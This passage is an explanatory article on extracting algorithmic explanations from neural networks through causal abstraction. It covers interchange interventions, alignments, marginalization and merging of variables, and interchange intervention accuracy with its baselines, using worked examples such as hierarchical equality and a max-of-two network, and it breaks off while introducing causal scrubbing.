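# Extracting high-level algorithmic explanations from trained neural networks

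## What does it mean to say that a network runs an algorithm?

A trained neural network performs an exact computation, but no programmer wrote its steps. An automatic procedure adjusted the network's thousands or billions of numbers until its outputs fitted a set of examples, and the resulting steps are not written down in readable form. Extracting a high-level algorithmic explanation means finding a short program, with few variables and intelligible steps, that describes how the network gets from input to output. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that reverse-engineers neural networks. It relies on a theory from the study of causation that specifies when a coarse model faithfully summarizes a detailed one.

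A network consists of layers of units, each of which holds one number, its activation. The activations of the first layer encode the input. Each unit in a later layer multiplies the previous layer's activations by fixed numbers (weights), adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(n) = max(0, n), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Without the non-linear function, extra layers would be redundant, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, add operations such as attention, which moves information between positions in a text, but they are also chains of explicit formulas over numbers.

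### Why neither the weights nor the outputs settle it

The usual teaching example is hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the correct output is True if the shapes match within both pairs or within neither. Two triangles followed by two squares give True, as do a triangle and a square followed by a square and a triangle. Two triangles followed by a triangle and a square give False. Psychologists have long used the task to test abstract thought because it involves judging whether two relations are the same. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that humans and chimpanzees succeed at the task while pigeons have not, and that some theorists expected neural networks to fail to generalise on such tasks.

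The obvious program has three steps. Compute Y1, whether the first pair matches; compute Y2, whether the second pair matches; output whether Y1 equals Y2. The same authors also give a network for the task that is small enough to run by hand. With a triangle coded as 0 and a square as 1, and the four inputs labelled n1 to n4, its formulas are:

- h1 = ReLU(n1 − n2), h2 = ReLU(n2 − n1), h3 = ReLU(n3 − n4), h4 = ReLU(n4 − n3)
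- k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), k2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2), k3 = ReLU(h1 + h2), k4 = ReLU(h3 + h4)
- o = ReLU(k1 + k2 − 0.99·k3 − 0.99·k4)

An output o of zero means True and a positive o means False. (The two weights of 0.99 have to carry a minus sign, or the network would answer False when both pairs differ.)

A patient reader can see from these formulas that h1 and h2 are both zero exactly when the first pair matches. But these weights were chosen by hand so that the network would follow the program. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), the main theoretical statement of the approach, also considers a network that learns the task by training, and says that looking at that network's weights "provides no insight" into whether it runs the three-step program. Anyone with the weights can reproduce every output and calculate the effect of any change, but the weights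 don't show which numbers matter or what they stand for. The neuroscientist David Marr called this missing description the algorithmic level, which lies between the physical details of a system and the function from inputs to outputs.

Checking a network's outputs does not show which algorithm it runs either, because two programs can compute the same function by different steps. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit for hierarchical equality. One variable, D1, records whether the first pair matches. Another, D2, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. With two kinds of shape, there are sixteen possible inputs, and this circuit gives the same output as the three-step program on all of them. But it has no variable for whether the second pair matches, and it does not use D1 to compute the output.

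Trained networks differ in this way too. Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. One solution that small transformers learn is called the Clock algorithm. As *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes it, the network turns the two numbers into rotations, adds the rotations with a trigonometric identity, and then rotates backwards by each candidate answer to get that candidate's logit, its raw output score. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that structurally similar networks tend to use a different method, Pizza, often with several imperfect copies running in parallel. Which method a network learns depends on its width and the strength of its attention, and the switch between the two is sharp.

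*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds the same more abstract procedure in both Clock and Pizza networks. Groups of units respond to roughly evenly spaced sets of numbers, and the output combines this partial information using an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Which algorithm a network runs therefore depends on the level of detail used to describe it, since Clock and Pizza networks differ at one level but agree at a coarser one.

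Harder behavioural tests rule out some algorithms but still don't show which one a network runs. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, trained four language-processing networks on sentence pairs in which "not" reverses an inference. For example, dancing entails moving, so not moving entails not dancing. They tested the networks on negated sentences with words that had not appeared under negation in training, and all four scored at least 90%. The three researchers still considered this weak evidence about what happens inside the networks, because no formal relationship connects success on a generalisation test with any particular internal structure.

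### The network as a causal model

To study the steps, researchers treat the network as a causal model. In the deterministic version that Geiger and colleagues use, a causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values, and one equation per variable that gives its value as a function of the others. The network is the low-level model. Its variables are the units, their values are real numbers, and the equations are the weighted sums and ReLUs. The three-step program is also a causal model, with input variables X1 to X4, intermediate variables Y1 and Y2, and an output Z. A run of either model is an assignment of values that satisfies all its equations. If no variable depends on itself through a loop, each input has exactly one run.

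An intervention replaces the equations of some variables with constants and leaves the other equations unchanged. If a researcher sets h1 to 1, the inputs stay the same, and k1 to k4 and o take the values their formulas now give. Interventions distinguish the two circuits. Forcing Y1 to its opposite value flips the three-step program's output on every input, whereas doing the same to D1 changes nothing in the copying circuit.

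Neural networks are unusually well suited to this kind of experiment because researchers can measure and set every variable exactly. This lets them directly test a claim about the steps a network performs. By contrast, an economist cannot rerun last year with a different interest rate, and a neuroscientist can set the activity of neurons only crudely.

### Interchange interventions

It is still difficult to choose which values to set, because Y1 can only be True or False, whereas h1 and h2 are real numbers, and most pairs of real numbers never occur as their values on any input. Holding h1 at 7.3 and h2 at 2.1, for example, does not correspond to anything in the program.

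An interchange intervention avoids the problem by using values from another run. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activations of a chosen group of units, then runs it on a second input, the base, while holding that group at the recorded values. Downstream units compute from the recorded values and the base run's other activations. The same operation works in the program, by setting a variable to the value it had on the source. The researcher can also set several non-overlapping groups at once, each from a different source.

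*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) illustrates the operation with a network that adds three numbers. The proposed program adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, replacing the base's partial sum with the source's makes the program output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, whereas the base alone gives 6 and the source alone gives 15. If some location in the network holds the partial sum, swapping the activations there must also produce 12, and must match the program's result for every other pair of inputs.

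In the same test on hierarchical equality in the small network, the base is two triangles followed by a triangle and a square, so Y1 is True, Y2 is False and the output is False. The source begins with a mismatched pair, so its Y1 is False. The swap replaces h1 and h2, the units that are supposed to represent Y1.

| Run | Inputs | h1, h2 | h3, h4 | o | Network's output | Program's Y1, Y2 | Program's output |
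|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | False | True, False | False |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | False | False, True | False |
| Base with Y1 from source | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | True | False, False | True |

The program predicts True after the swap because Y1 and Y2 are now both False and therefore equal. The network also outputs True, even though neither input gives True by itself. If h1 and h2 had carried only the source's final answer, the swap would have produced False. The copying circuit fails this test, because replacing D1 with its value from the source leaves the output at False, where the three-step program predicts True. The swap reveals this difference, which could not be detected from correct answers on all sixteen inputs.

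### Alignment and constructive abstraction

The swap relied on the assumption that h1 and h2 stand for Y1. An alignment makes such assumptions explicit. It assigns each variable of the program its own group of units, with no unit in two groups, and sets aside any remaining units. It also specifies how to translate the activations of each group into a value of the corresponding variable. In the small network, each input unit stands for one shape. The pair h1 and h2 stands for Y1, and translates to True when the two activations are equal. The pair h3 and h4 stands for Y2 in the same way, and o stands for Z, with zero meaning True. The units k1 to k4 are set aside.

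The translations can be partial, since activations that never occur need no meaning. Researchers rarely have a formula such as "h1 equals h2" for hidden units, so the standard construction runs the network and the program on the same input and assigns the group's activations the value that the program's variable has on that input. If two inputs produce identical activations in the group for Y1, but Y1 is True on one and False on the other, the activations have no consistent meaning and the alignment fails before anyone performs a swap.

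An alignment fixes two maps. The map τ translates a complete state of the network into a complete state of the program, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the program. The map ω covers only interventions that set whole groups. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) shows why with an example that describes an election by the totals of three blocs of 33 voters each. Forcing the third voter to vote yes has no clear counterpart at the level of blocs, because that bloc's total still depends on the other 32 voters. Likewise, setting h1 without h2 in the small network has no clear counterpart in the program.

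With these maps the requirement on an explanation fits in one line. Write Run(L, i) for the complete state that the low-level model L reaches under intervention i, and Run(H, j) for the state that the high-level program H reaches under intervention j. Then for every intervention i that ω can translate,

τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i)).

Under the equation, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same state as translating the intervention and then running the program. Beckers and Halpern picture this as two routes from the low level to the high level that end at the same place, and mathematicians say that such a diagram commutes. In the swap above, setting h1 to 1 and h2 to 0 on the base input gives o = 0, and the resulting state translates to Y1 False, Y2 False, Z True. Setting Y1 to False in the program on the same shapes gives the same three values. The equation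 covers the intermediate variables as well as the output, so a program that gets Z right but Y2 wrong does not satisfy it.

When the equation holds for every such intervention, the program is a constructive abstraction of the network under that alignment. Geiger and colleagues verified this by computer for a larger hand-built network with three kinds of shape, testing 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources. Trained networks seldom pass every such test, and researchers usually report their interchange intervention accuracy, the share of sampled swaps after which the network and the program give the same output.

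Total blood cholesterol is an example of a failed abstraction. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) describes how doctors once treated it as a cause of heart disease, but trials of diets that raised it gave contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart. Two diets can therefore raise the total equally but have opposite effects on heart disease. No equation that uses only the total can correctly predict the results of both diets.

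When an abstraction holds, we can ignore much of the network's detail by discarding some units, merging others and coarsening their values. We can also leave out connections. Nearly every unit in a trained network feeds every unit in the next layer, but Y1 depends on only two shapes. Leaving out the other two shapes amounts to claiming that their activity may reach the units for Y1 but never changes the value of Y1 that those units represent.

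Researchers disagree about whether this is all there is to running an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard defend only a looser version, and only as a necessary condition. They hold that a system implements a program only if the program is a constructive abstraction of the system after some invertible re-description of the system's variables. The looser version matters for trained networks because they tend to spread one variable over many overlapping units. The copying circuit also meets this looser condition, because D1 and D2 together determine Y1 and Y2, and vice versa. They leave open whether that circuit should count as running the three-step program.

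The theory was first developed outside AI. In 2017 Rubenstein and colleagues asked when two causal models at different levels of detail, such as the motions of some 10²² molecules and the temperature of the gas they form, agree about the effects of interventions. They defined an "exact transformation" by a probabilistic version of the equation above. Beckers and Halpern found that definition too permissive, because two completely unrelated models can each count as an exact transformation of the other if few enough interventions are allowed. They tightened it in stages, ending with constructive abstraction, in which every high-level variable has its own group of low-level ones. The interchange intervention was developed separately, in the 2020 study of negation, where Geiger and colleagues performed about seven million swaps at one location in BERT, an early transformer language model. They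 found four sets of examples, the largest with 98 members out of 2,678, on which the network's behaviour under swaps matched a simple algorithm for negation. The sets were far larger than chance would produce but covered far less than the whole task, and Geiger and colleagues conceded that the method was "not yet formally grounded". Their 2021 paper supplied the grounding by treating swaps as tests of constructive abstraction. It also set out a routine procedure of proposing a program, searching for an alignment and testing it by swapping. In 2025 Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to interventions that modify a unit's equation instead of replacing it with a constant, which allows tests of variables that share units.

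## How do discarding, merging and coarsening turn a network into a program?

An alignment specifies which units to set aside, how to group the rest, and how to translate each group's activations into a value of a program variable. Geiger and colleagues call the three corresponding operations marginalization, variable merge and value merge. Separating them is useful because each removes a different kind of information, and a researcher can check the simplified model after each one. The example they use to illustrate the operations fails such a check at the last step.

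### The three operations

In this notation, Π_X is the group of units that stands for the program variable X, Π_⊥ is the set of leftover units, and π_X translates the group's activations into values of X. Every value of X must be the translation of at least one setting of those activations. In each operation, only one of these three parts changes anything.

| Operation | Groups | Leftover units | Translation |
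|---|---|---|---|
| Marginalization of a set S | {Y} for each unit Y outside S | S | π_Y(y) = y |
| Variable merge | Π_X* for each new variable X* | none | π_X*(y) = y, where y lists the values of the whole group |
| Value merge | {X} for each variable X | none | π_X = δ_X, a function that may send many values to one |

Marginalization deletes the units in S and substitutes each deleted unit's formula into the formulas of the units it fed. The deleted unit's inputs then feed those units directly. For example, if b = 2a and c = b + 1, deleting b leaves c = 2a + 1.

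Variable merge replaces a group of variables with one variable whose value is the list of all its members' values. For example, merging two units with activations 2 and 0 gives a single variable with the value (2, 0), so no value is lost. The new variable keeps all the members' incoming and outgoing connections to variables outside the group.

Value merge, or coarsening, keeps the same variables but groups their possible values into fewer. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) gives the example of reducing 100 yes-or-no votes on a new law to one total. Merging the votes produces a single variable with 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, one for each pattern of votes, and coarsening reduces these to the 101 possible totals. The merge has to come first here because coarsening a single vote can't produce a total.

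### Why three operations are enough

Any alignment is a marginalization followed by a variable merge and a value merge. To state this exactly, Geiger and colleagues first define what it means to apply one alignment after another. The final group for a variable contains every original unit that reaches it through some intermediate variable. The leftover set contains everything that either alignment drops, and the translations apply in turn. The proof then builds the three operations from an arbitrary alignment:

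1. Marginalize Π_⊥. The remaining units are exactly those that belong to some group.
2. Merge each group Π_X into one variable X*. The values of X* are the joint activations of the units in Π_X.
3. Apply a value merge with δ_X = π_X. The definition permits this, because π_X already takes joint activations of Π_X as its input and reaches every value of X.

The combined alignment has Π_X as the group for X, since step 2 put exactly those units into X*. Its leftover set is Π_⊥, since only step 1 drops anything. The first two translations don't change values, so the combined translation is π_X. The combined alignment is therefore the one the proof started from.

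The result depends on the groups not overlapping. Beckers and Halpern describe a falling object at a low level by its mass, velocity and height, and at a high level by its kinetic and potential energy. Both energies depend on mass, so the three low-level variables can't be split into separate groups that each determine one energy. When high-level variables depend on the same units in a trained network, researchers may rotate the activations into new coordinates before grouping them.

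The proposition guarantees that discarding, merging and coarsening can express any proposed correspondence between units and variables, but not that some program behaves like the network under that correspondence.

### A network for the larger of two numbers

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the operations with a network that takes two positive numbers, x1 and x2, and returns the larger:

- y1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
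- y2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- y3 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- z = ½(y1 + y2 + y3)

At most one of y1 and y2 is positive, and their sum is the absolute difference between the inputs. The network therefore adds this difference to the sum of the inputs and halves the result. For inputs 5 and 3, the three units hold 2, 0 and 8, and the output is ½(2 + 0 + 8) = 5.

The first step discards y3. Both inputs are positive, so the ReLU in y3 never changes anything, and x1 + x2 can replace y3 in the output formula: z = ½(y1 + y2 + x1 + x2). The second step merges y1 and y2 into one variable, Y\*, whose value is the pair (y1, y2). The output formula stays the same, except that y1 and y2 now come from the pair.

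The third step coarsens the pair to one bit, Y\*, which is meant to record whether x1 is the larger input. The resulting program returns x1 if the bit is 1 and x2 otherwise, so its output is z = Y\*·x1 + (1 − Y\*)·x2.

In both the preprint and the journal version, Geiger and colleagues set the bit to 1 when y1 ≥ 0. A ReLU never produces a negative number, so this condition always holds, and the program would return x1 on every input. The condition should be y1 > 0, which holds exactly when x1 is greater than x2. When the inputs are equal, the bit is 0 and the program correctly returns x2. With this correction, the one-bit program matches the network's output on every pair of positive numbers.

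### The swap that the one-bit program fails

Suppose the base input is (5, 3) and the source input is (10, 1). The pair is (9, 0) on the source. Setting the pair to (9, 0) during the base run leaves y3 at 8, so the network outputs ½(9 + 0 + 8) = 8.5. In the one-bit program, the bit is 1 on both inputs, so the swap changes nothing and the program outputs 5.

The program that stops after the second step still holds the whole pair. It gives ½(9 + 0 + 5 + 3) = 8.5 and passes, so the fault is in the coarsening, which dropped the size of the difference between the inputs.

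A second fault appears with other sources. In the table, the base is always (5, 3), and the last column is for coarsening the pair to the sum y1 + y2 instead.

| Source | Pair | Network | Program with the pair | One-bit program | Program with the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (2, 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (10, 1) | (9, 0) | 8.5 | 8.5 | 5 | 8.5 |
| (3, 5) | (0, 2) | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| (1, 10) | (0, 9) | 8.5 | 8.5 | 3 | 8.5 |

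With (3, 5) as the source, the gap is the same size as in the base, but the other input is larger. The network's output stays the same, while the program's output changes from 5 to 3. The network's output formula adds y1 and y2, so it doesn't matter which is positive. Once the pair is set, the network's output depends on the size of the difference but not its direction, whereas the bit records only the direction.

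For a base (a, b) and a source (c, d), the network outputs ½(|c − d| + a + b) after the swap, and the program outputs a or b. The two agree only if c − d = a − b, in which case the swap replaces the activations with identical values. If the inputs are whole numbers from 1 to 10, that happens for 670 of the 10,000 combinations of base and source. The one-bit program therefore has an interchange intervention accuracy of 6.7%, although it is right on all 100 ordinary runs.

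Coarsening to the sum y1 + y2 gives a program that computes the gap between the inputs, adds it to their total, and halves the result. This program passes every swap and describes how this network gets its answer, though it is less familiar than "compare the two and return the larger".

Geiger and colleagues state that each step yields a constructive abstraction of the model before it, and that the final program is a constructive abstraction of the original network. By their definition, the third step does not yield one, even with the corrected threshold. The definition requires the two models to agree under every intervention that the alignment can translate. Setting the pair to (9, 0) is such an intervention, because it sets a whole group to activations that occur on a real input.

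Allowing interventions only on the inputs could save the claim. Exact transformation, the looser notion of Rubenstein and colleagues, permits this because the researcher chooses which interventions count, though they warn that their own examples would stop being exact if the set of allowed interventions were larger. Constructive abstraction leaves no such choice. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), which restates the definition in more general mathematical terms, requires a match for interventions on every set of the program's non-input variables. Without interventions on the pair, the test would check only the outputs, so any other correct way of finding the larger number would also pass.

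### When values can safely share a name

The preprint, but not the journal version, contains a smaller example of the same problem. In the preprint, Geiger and colleagues treat the three operations as ways to build a program automatically from a network and an alignment. The construction accepts a value for a program variable whenever some low-level state translates to that value and satisfies the equations of the variable's group.

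The example has two variables. X can be 0 or 1, and its equation sets it to 0. Y can be 2 or 3, and its equation is Y = X + 2. The alignment translates Y unchanged into a variable W, but it translates both values of X into the single value True of a variable Z. The construction then accepts W = 2 because X could be 0, and W = 3 because X could be 1, so the equation it produces for W is W = W, which any value satisfies. The original model has one run, X = 0 and Y = 2. The new model is not a constructive abstraction because it has two runs, one with W = 2 and one with W = 3.

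Setting X to 0 and setting X to 1 both translate to setting Z to True, but the first gives Y = 2 and the second gives Y = 3. Because Z has the same value in both cases, the program cannot predict both results, whatever equation it uses for W.

The same construction would produce the same defect in the network that computes the larger of two numbers. If the inputs are 5 and 3 and the bit is 1, the underlying pair could be (g, 0) for any positive gap g, so the construction would accept any output above 4. The rule "return x1" selects one of these outputs, 5. This agrees with ordinary runs, where the gap always matches the inputs, but it doesn't follow from the bit.

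The preprint leaves open the exact conditions under which the construction succeeds. In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Xia and Bareinboim (2024) give such a condition, the abstract invariance condition, for acyclic models whose variables have finitely many values. It requires that whenever two low-level states have the same translation, applying any group's equations to each state gives results that also share a translation. They prove that a program matching the low-level model exists if and only if that model, or another that behaves identically under all interventions, meets the condition.

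Total cholesterol fails this condition because it merges states with opposite effects on the heart. Xia and Bareinboim show that the difference LDL − HDL can work instead. In their version, each kind of cholesterol is either low (0) or high (1), so the difference merges only the both-low and both-high states, which have the same effect. The sum is also safe in the network for the larger number, since it merges pairs such as (9, 0) and (0, 9), which have the same effect on the output, but not (2, 0) and (9, 0), which have different effects.

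Coarsening to one bit works in the small network for hierarchical equality. This network also adds up two units, h1 and h2, which hold the positive and negative parts of a difference. But with shapes coded as 0 and 1, the pair can only be (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the last two have the same sum. Reducing the pair to "equal" or "unequal" therefore keeps everything the later units use. The two networks do nearly the same arithmetic at this step, and whether one bit is enough depends on the range of numbers that reaches the step.

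A similar condition applies to averaging. Rubenstein and colleagues consider one layer of variables that feeds another through fixed weights, and replace each layer with its average. The replacement is exact if every variable in the first layer has the same total outgoing weight and interventions set whole layers at once. Suppose instead that the first layer has two variables, with total outgoing weights of 1 and 3. The settings (4, 0) and (0, 4) have the same average but contribute totals of 4 and 12 to the second layer, so the first layer's average no longer determines the second layer's. There is no reason to expect training to produce equal totals.

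A coarser description can be better than a more detailed one. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a trained bird pecks at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, saying that crimson caused the peck wrongly suggests that the bird would not have pecked at a scarlet one. Saying that red caused it avoids this error, because "red" merges the shades that have the same effect on the bird.

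### What each operation removes

Marginalization removes possible interventions. In the original network, a researcher can set y3 to 20, which changes the output on the inputs 5 and 3 from 5 to ½(2 + 0 + 20) = 11. After the first step, y3 is gone and can't be set. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that discarding variables is exact if nothing else depends on them or if no allowed intervention sets them. The output depends on y3, so only the second condition can apply here.

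Beckers and Halpern's stricter definition forbids discarding y3. Their rule translates an intervention according to which high-level states it leaves possible. Setting y3 to 20 rules out none of them, so it translates to no intervention. The equation for abstraction then requires that it have no effect on the remaining variables, and the jump from 5 to 11 violates this. Geiger and colleagues used the same rule in the preprint, but in the journal version they leave interventions on discarded units without a translation, which makes the first step valid. The journal's definition therefore lets a researcher discard a unit that matters greatly, so practical methods need separate scores to decide which units to drop.

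Merging variables means they can no longer be intervened on separately. In the original network, a researcher can set y1 to 9 and let y2 still respond to the inputs. Once the two are merged into a pair, any intervention has to fix both. Xia and Bareinboim give the example of a diet study that merges carbohydrates, fat and protein into one variable. The simplified model can't represent the effect of setting carbohydrates to 5 grams without also fixing fat and protein.

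Merging can also create loops. If a feeds b and b feeds c, a variable made of a and c both feeds b and depends on it. Xia and Bareinboim exclude such groupings. Geiger and colleagues allow them, and give an example based on bubble sort, which sorts a list by passing through it repeatedly and swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Merging all the successive values at each position of the list into one variable makes the variables for different positions depend on one another.

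Value merge removes distinctions between values. In the diet study, the merged variable still distinguishes 5 grams of carbohydrate alone from 5 grams of protein alone. The researchers then coarsen it to calories, counting 4 per gram of carbohydrate or protein and 9 per gram of fat, so both meals become 20 calories. If protein and carbohydrate affect body weight differently, no equation based on calories alone can predict the effect of both meals. Grouping a network's activations into the states of a finite-state machine carries the same risk, because activations that share a state may lead to different next states.

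## How is a proposed explanation tested by intervention?

Coarsening can merge values that the rest of the network treats differently, and ordinary runs won't reveal the fault. To find it, researchers repeat the swap described in the first section on many inputs:

1. Choose a program and an alignment.
2. Draw a base input and a source input. To test several variables at once, draw one source for each.
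3. Make the same swap in the program and in the network.
4. Compare the two outputs, and repeat with new inputs.

For a single variable and N possible inputs, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of matching outputs, is

IIA = (1/N²) · Σ over all pairs (b, s) of 1[H(b, s) = L(b, s)].

Here H(b, s) is the program's output on base b when the variable is set to the value it takes on source s, and L(b, s) is the network's output after the matching swap, translated into the program's terms. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. Because the number of pairs grows quickly, researchers usually test a random sample. The general definition replaces the plain average with an average over any probability distribution on swaps.

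If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing. The network and the program then give their ordinary outputs, and the IIA is the share of inputs on which they agree. If the program solves the task correctly, this share is the network's ordinary accuracy. So only pairs of different inputs provide evidence about internal steps.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The task is logical AND. Each input is 1 (true) or 0 (false), and the answer is True only if both are 1. The network has two hidden units:

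- h1 = 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2
- h2 = 0.05·x1 + 0.5·x2
- o = h1 + h2 − 1, where a positive o means True

The program stores x1 and x2 in the variables V1 and V2, then checks whether both are 1. The alignment pairs h1 with V1 and h2 with V2. The network's o is 0.05 on the input (1, 1) and −0.45 or lower on the other three inputs, so the network answers correctly on all four.

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping h1 should give True, because V1 and V2 are both 1 in the program. The network instead computes 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05 and answers False. Each hidden unit also receives a little of the other input, and the total passes the threshold only when both of these small contributions are present. With 16 pairs of inputs and two variables, there are 32 possible swaps. Six of them fail, so the IIA is 81.25%, although the network's accuracy is 100%.

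### What a score has to beat

An IIA of 81.25% should be compared with the 75% that h1 would score if it had no effect on the output and another part of the network computed AND correctly. Swapping h1 would then leave the network's answer for the base unchanged. The program would predict a different answer only when x2 is 1 in the base and x1 differs between base and source, which happens for one pair in four, so the network and the program would agree on the other three. The real network gets only a quarter of the way from 75% to 100%.

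The same calculation gives a lower starting point for hierarchical equality. Suppose a researcher aligns Y1, the variable for whether the first pair matches, with units that have no effect. An accurate network still outputs whether the base's Y1 equals the base's Y2, while the program compares the source's Y1 with the base's Y2. The two answers agree exactly when base and source have the same Y1, so the IIA is 0.5 if Y1 differs in half the sampled base-source pairs.

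Aligning Y1 with an entire hidden layer is the opposite mistake, and it can give the same score. The swap then transfers everything, so the network gives the source's answer. This answer matches the program's whenever the base and source have the same Y2, which is again half the time if Y2 is True on half the inputs. An IIA of 0.5 on this task is therefore no evidence for an alignment.

These baselines depend on how the researcher draws the inputs. If the first pair matches with probability p, useless units score p² + (1 − p)². With two equally likely shapes, p is 1/2 and the baseline is 0.5. With ten, p is 1/10 and the baseline rises to 0.82, because most inputs have a mismatched first pair and most swaps make no difference. Testing only input pairs that differ in Y1 lowers the baseline to zero. A reported IIA therefore means little without the baseline for the same sample.

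The choice of inputs matters for real mechanisms too. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained an image network on grids of four handwritten digits, in which the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. A digit from 0 to 3 selects the top right, 4 to 6 the bottom left, and 7 to 9 the bottom right. The program reads all four digits, then selects one. The training pictures left out some combinations of digit and position, such as a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right. After standard training, the same network, program and alignment had an IIA of 88.8% on training pictures but 20.6% on test pictures with the missing combinations.

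### Average error and worst-case error

IIA treats every mismatch alike, so an answer that is off by 1 counts the same as one that is off by 1,000. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, measure how far apart the two models are instead. They start from a distance d between states of the high-level program. A user who doesn't care about some variable can give it a weight of zero in d. In the notation used earlier for abstraction, the program is then an α-approximate abstraction if

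d(τ(Run(L, i)), Run(H, ω(i))) ≤ α

for every allowed intervention i and every input. An α of zero gives back exact abstraction. Since d can compare complete states, this definition can also penalise errors in intermediate variables, whereas IIA compares only outputs.

This is a worst-case standard, and Beckers and colleagues also define two less strict ones. The first averages the distance over inputs for each intervention, then takes the largest average. The second is the probability that the error is at least β, for users who can tolerate small errors but not large ones.

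An example from Geiger and colleagues shows how far these measures can diverge. The low-level model adds two whole numbers. The program sees only their last digits and adds those, without carrying a ten into the next column. For 17 + 28 = 45, the correct last digit is 5, but the program returns 7 + 8 = 15. It is off by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of digits. (The example's text describes a program that adds multiples of ten, while its formulas use last digits. Either version is off by 10 on the same 45 pairs.)

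| Measure | Last digits from 0 to 9 | Last digits from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 55% | 100% |
| Mean error | 4.5 | 0 |
| Probability of an error of at least 10 | 45% | 0% |
| Largest error | 10 | 0 |

The program is always either exactly right or off by 10, so the mean error of 4.5 does not match its error on any input. If the test inputs contain only small digits, the program gets a perfect score on every measure.

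Geiger and colleagues let the user choose the measure, and note that some inputs may require a perfectly faithful explanation for safety reasons. Sampling can't show that an explanation is perfectly faithful. If 1,000 random swaps all match, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 0.3%, and the failures could be concentrated on the inputs that matter most. Ruling out any failure requires either an exhaustive test, as in the small hand-built networks, or a proof.

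Still, judging an explanation by its worst case can be too strict. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to 70°F. One could superheat one corner and freeze the rest until the average is right, but no heater works like this, and a theory of room temperature shouldn't be rejected for failing in such a case. They therefore also allow a probability distribution over the low-level ways of carrying out a high-level intervention. Interchange interventions are limited in a similar way, since each swapped group takes only activations that occur on some real input.

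Errors can also grow when activations are translated into program values. If a program exactly abstracts a network, any other program that is always within α of it is also within α of the network. This bound no longer holds if a researcher approximates the network first and then abstracts, because distances between activations may be unrelated to distances between program values. For example, a tiny change in an activation near a threshold can flip a variable from True to False.

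### Swapping along one route, or in several places

An ordinary swap changes a unit's value for every unit it feeds. In the small network for hierarchical equality from the first section, h1 and h2 feed k1, k2 and k3, so swapping them can alter all three. Path patching restricts the swap to chosen connections. The researcher first computes the receiving unit's value using the sender's activation from the source and all other activations from the base. The researcher then runs the network on the base again and fixes only the receiving unit at this value, while the sender keeps its base value for all other units.

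The table applies this to h1 and h2. In the first case the base is 0, 0, 0, 1 and the source is 1, 0, 0, 0, as in the earlier example. In the second case the base is 1, 0, 0, 1 and the source is 0, 0, 0, 0.

| Connections that carry the swap | Output, first case | Output, second case |
|---|---|---|
| None | False | True |
| To k1 only | False | True |
| To k2 only | True | True |
| To k3 only | True | True |
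| To k2 and k3 | True | False |
| To k1, k2 and k3 | True | False |

In the first case, the route through either k2 or k3 is enough to change the answer. In the second, only both together change it. A researcher who tried only one base, and one route at a time, could conclude that k2 and k3 are interchangeable, or that neither matters. The route through k1 has no effect here, but it does when the second pair matches.

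Swapping whole variables one at a time can miss faults for a similar reason. Suppose a network checks five times whether a number lies between 5 and 10, and outputs the majority result. A wrong program has two variables that check only whether the number is at least 5, two that check only whether it is at most 10, and one that checks both. The program outputs True if at least four of the five variables are True. Every swap of a single variable gives the same output in the network and the program, so the wrong program scores 100%.

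Swapping two variables at once exposes the difference between the network and the program. With 7 as the base and 1 as the source, swapping both "at least 5" variables leaves three of the network's five checks true, so its majority answer is True. The program also has three of its five variables True, but it needs four, so it returns False.

### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions test whether changing a variable has the effect that the program predicts. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, instead tests changes to the network's activations that should not harm its performance if the explanation is right. The method makes as many of these changes as it can.

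Their example is a network that receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, unit A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, unit B does the same for the second number, and unit D combines the two with "or". A fourth unit, C, and the third number are irrelevant. On the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), the first number is greater than 3 both times, so A's activation on one input should be a fair substitute for its activation on the other. C's activation could come from any input at all. The full algorithm works backwards from the output:

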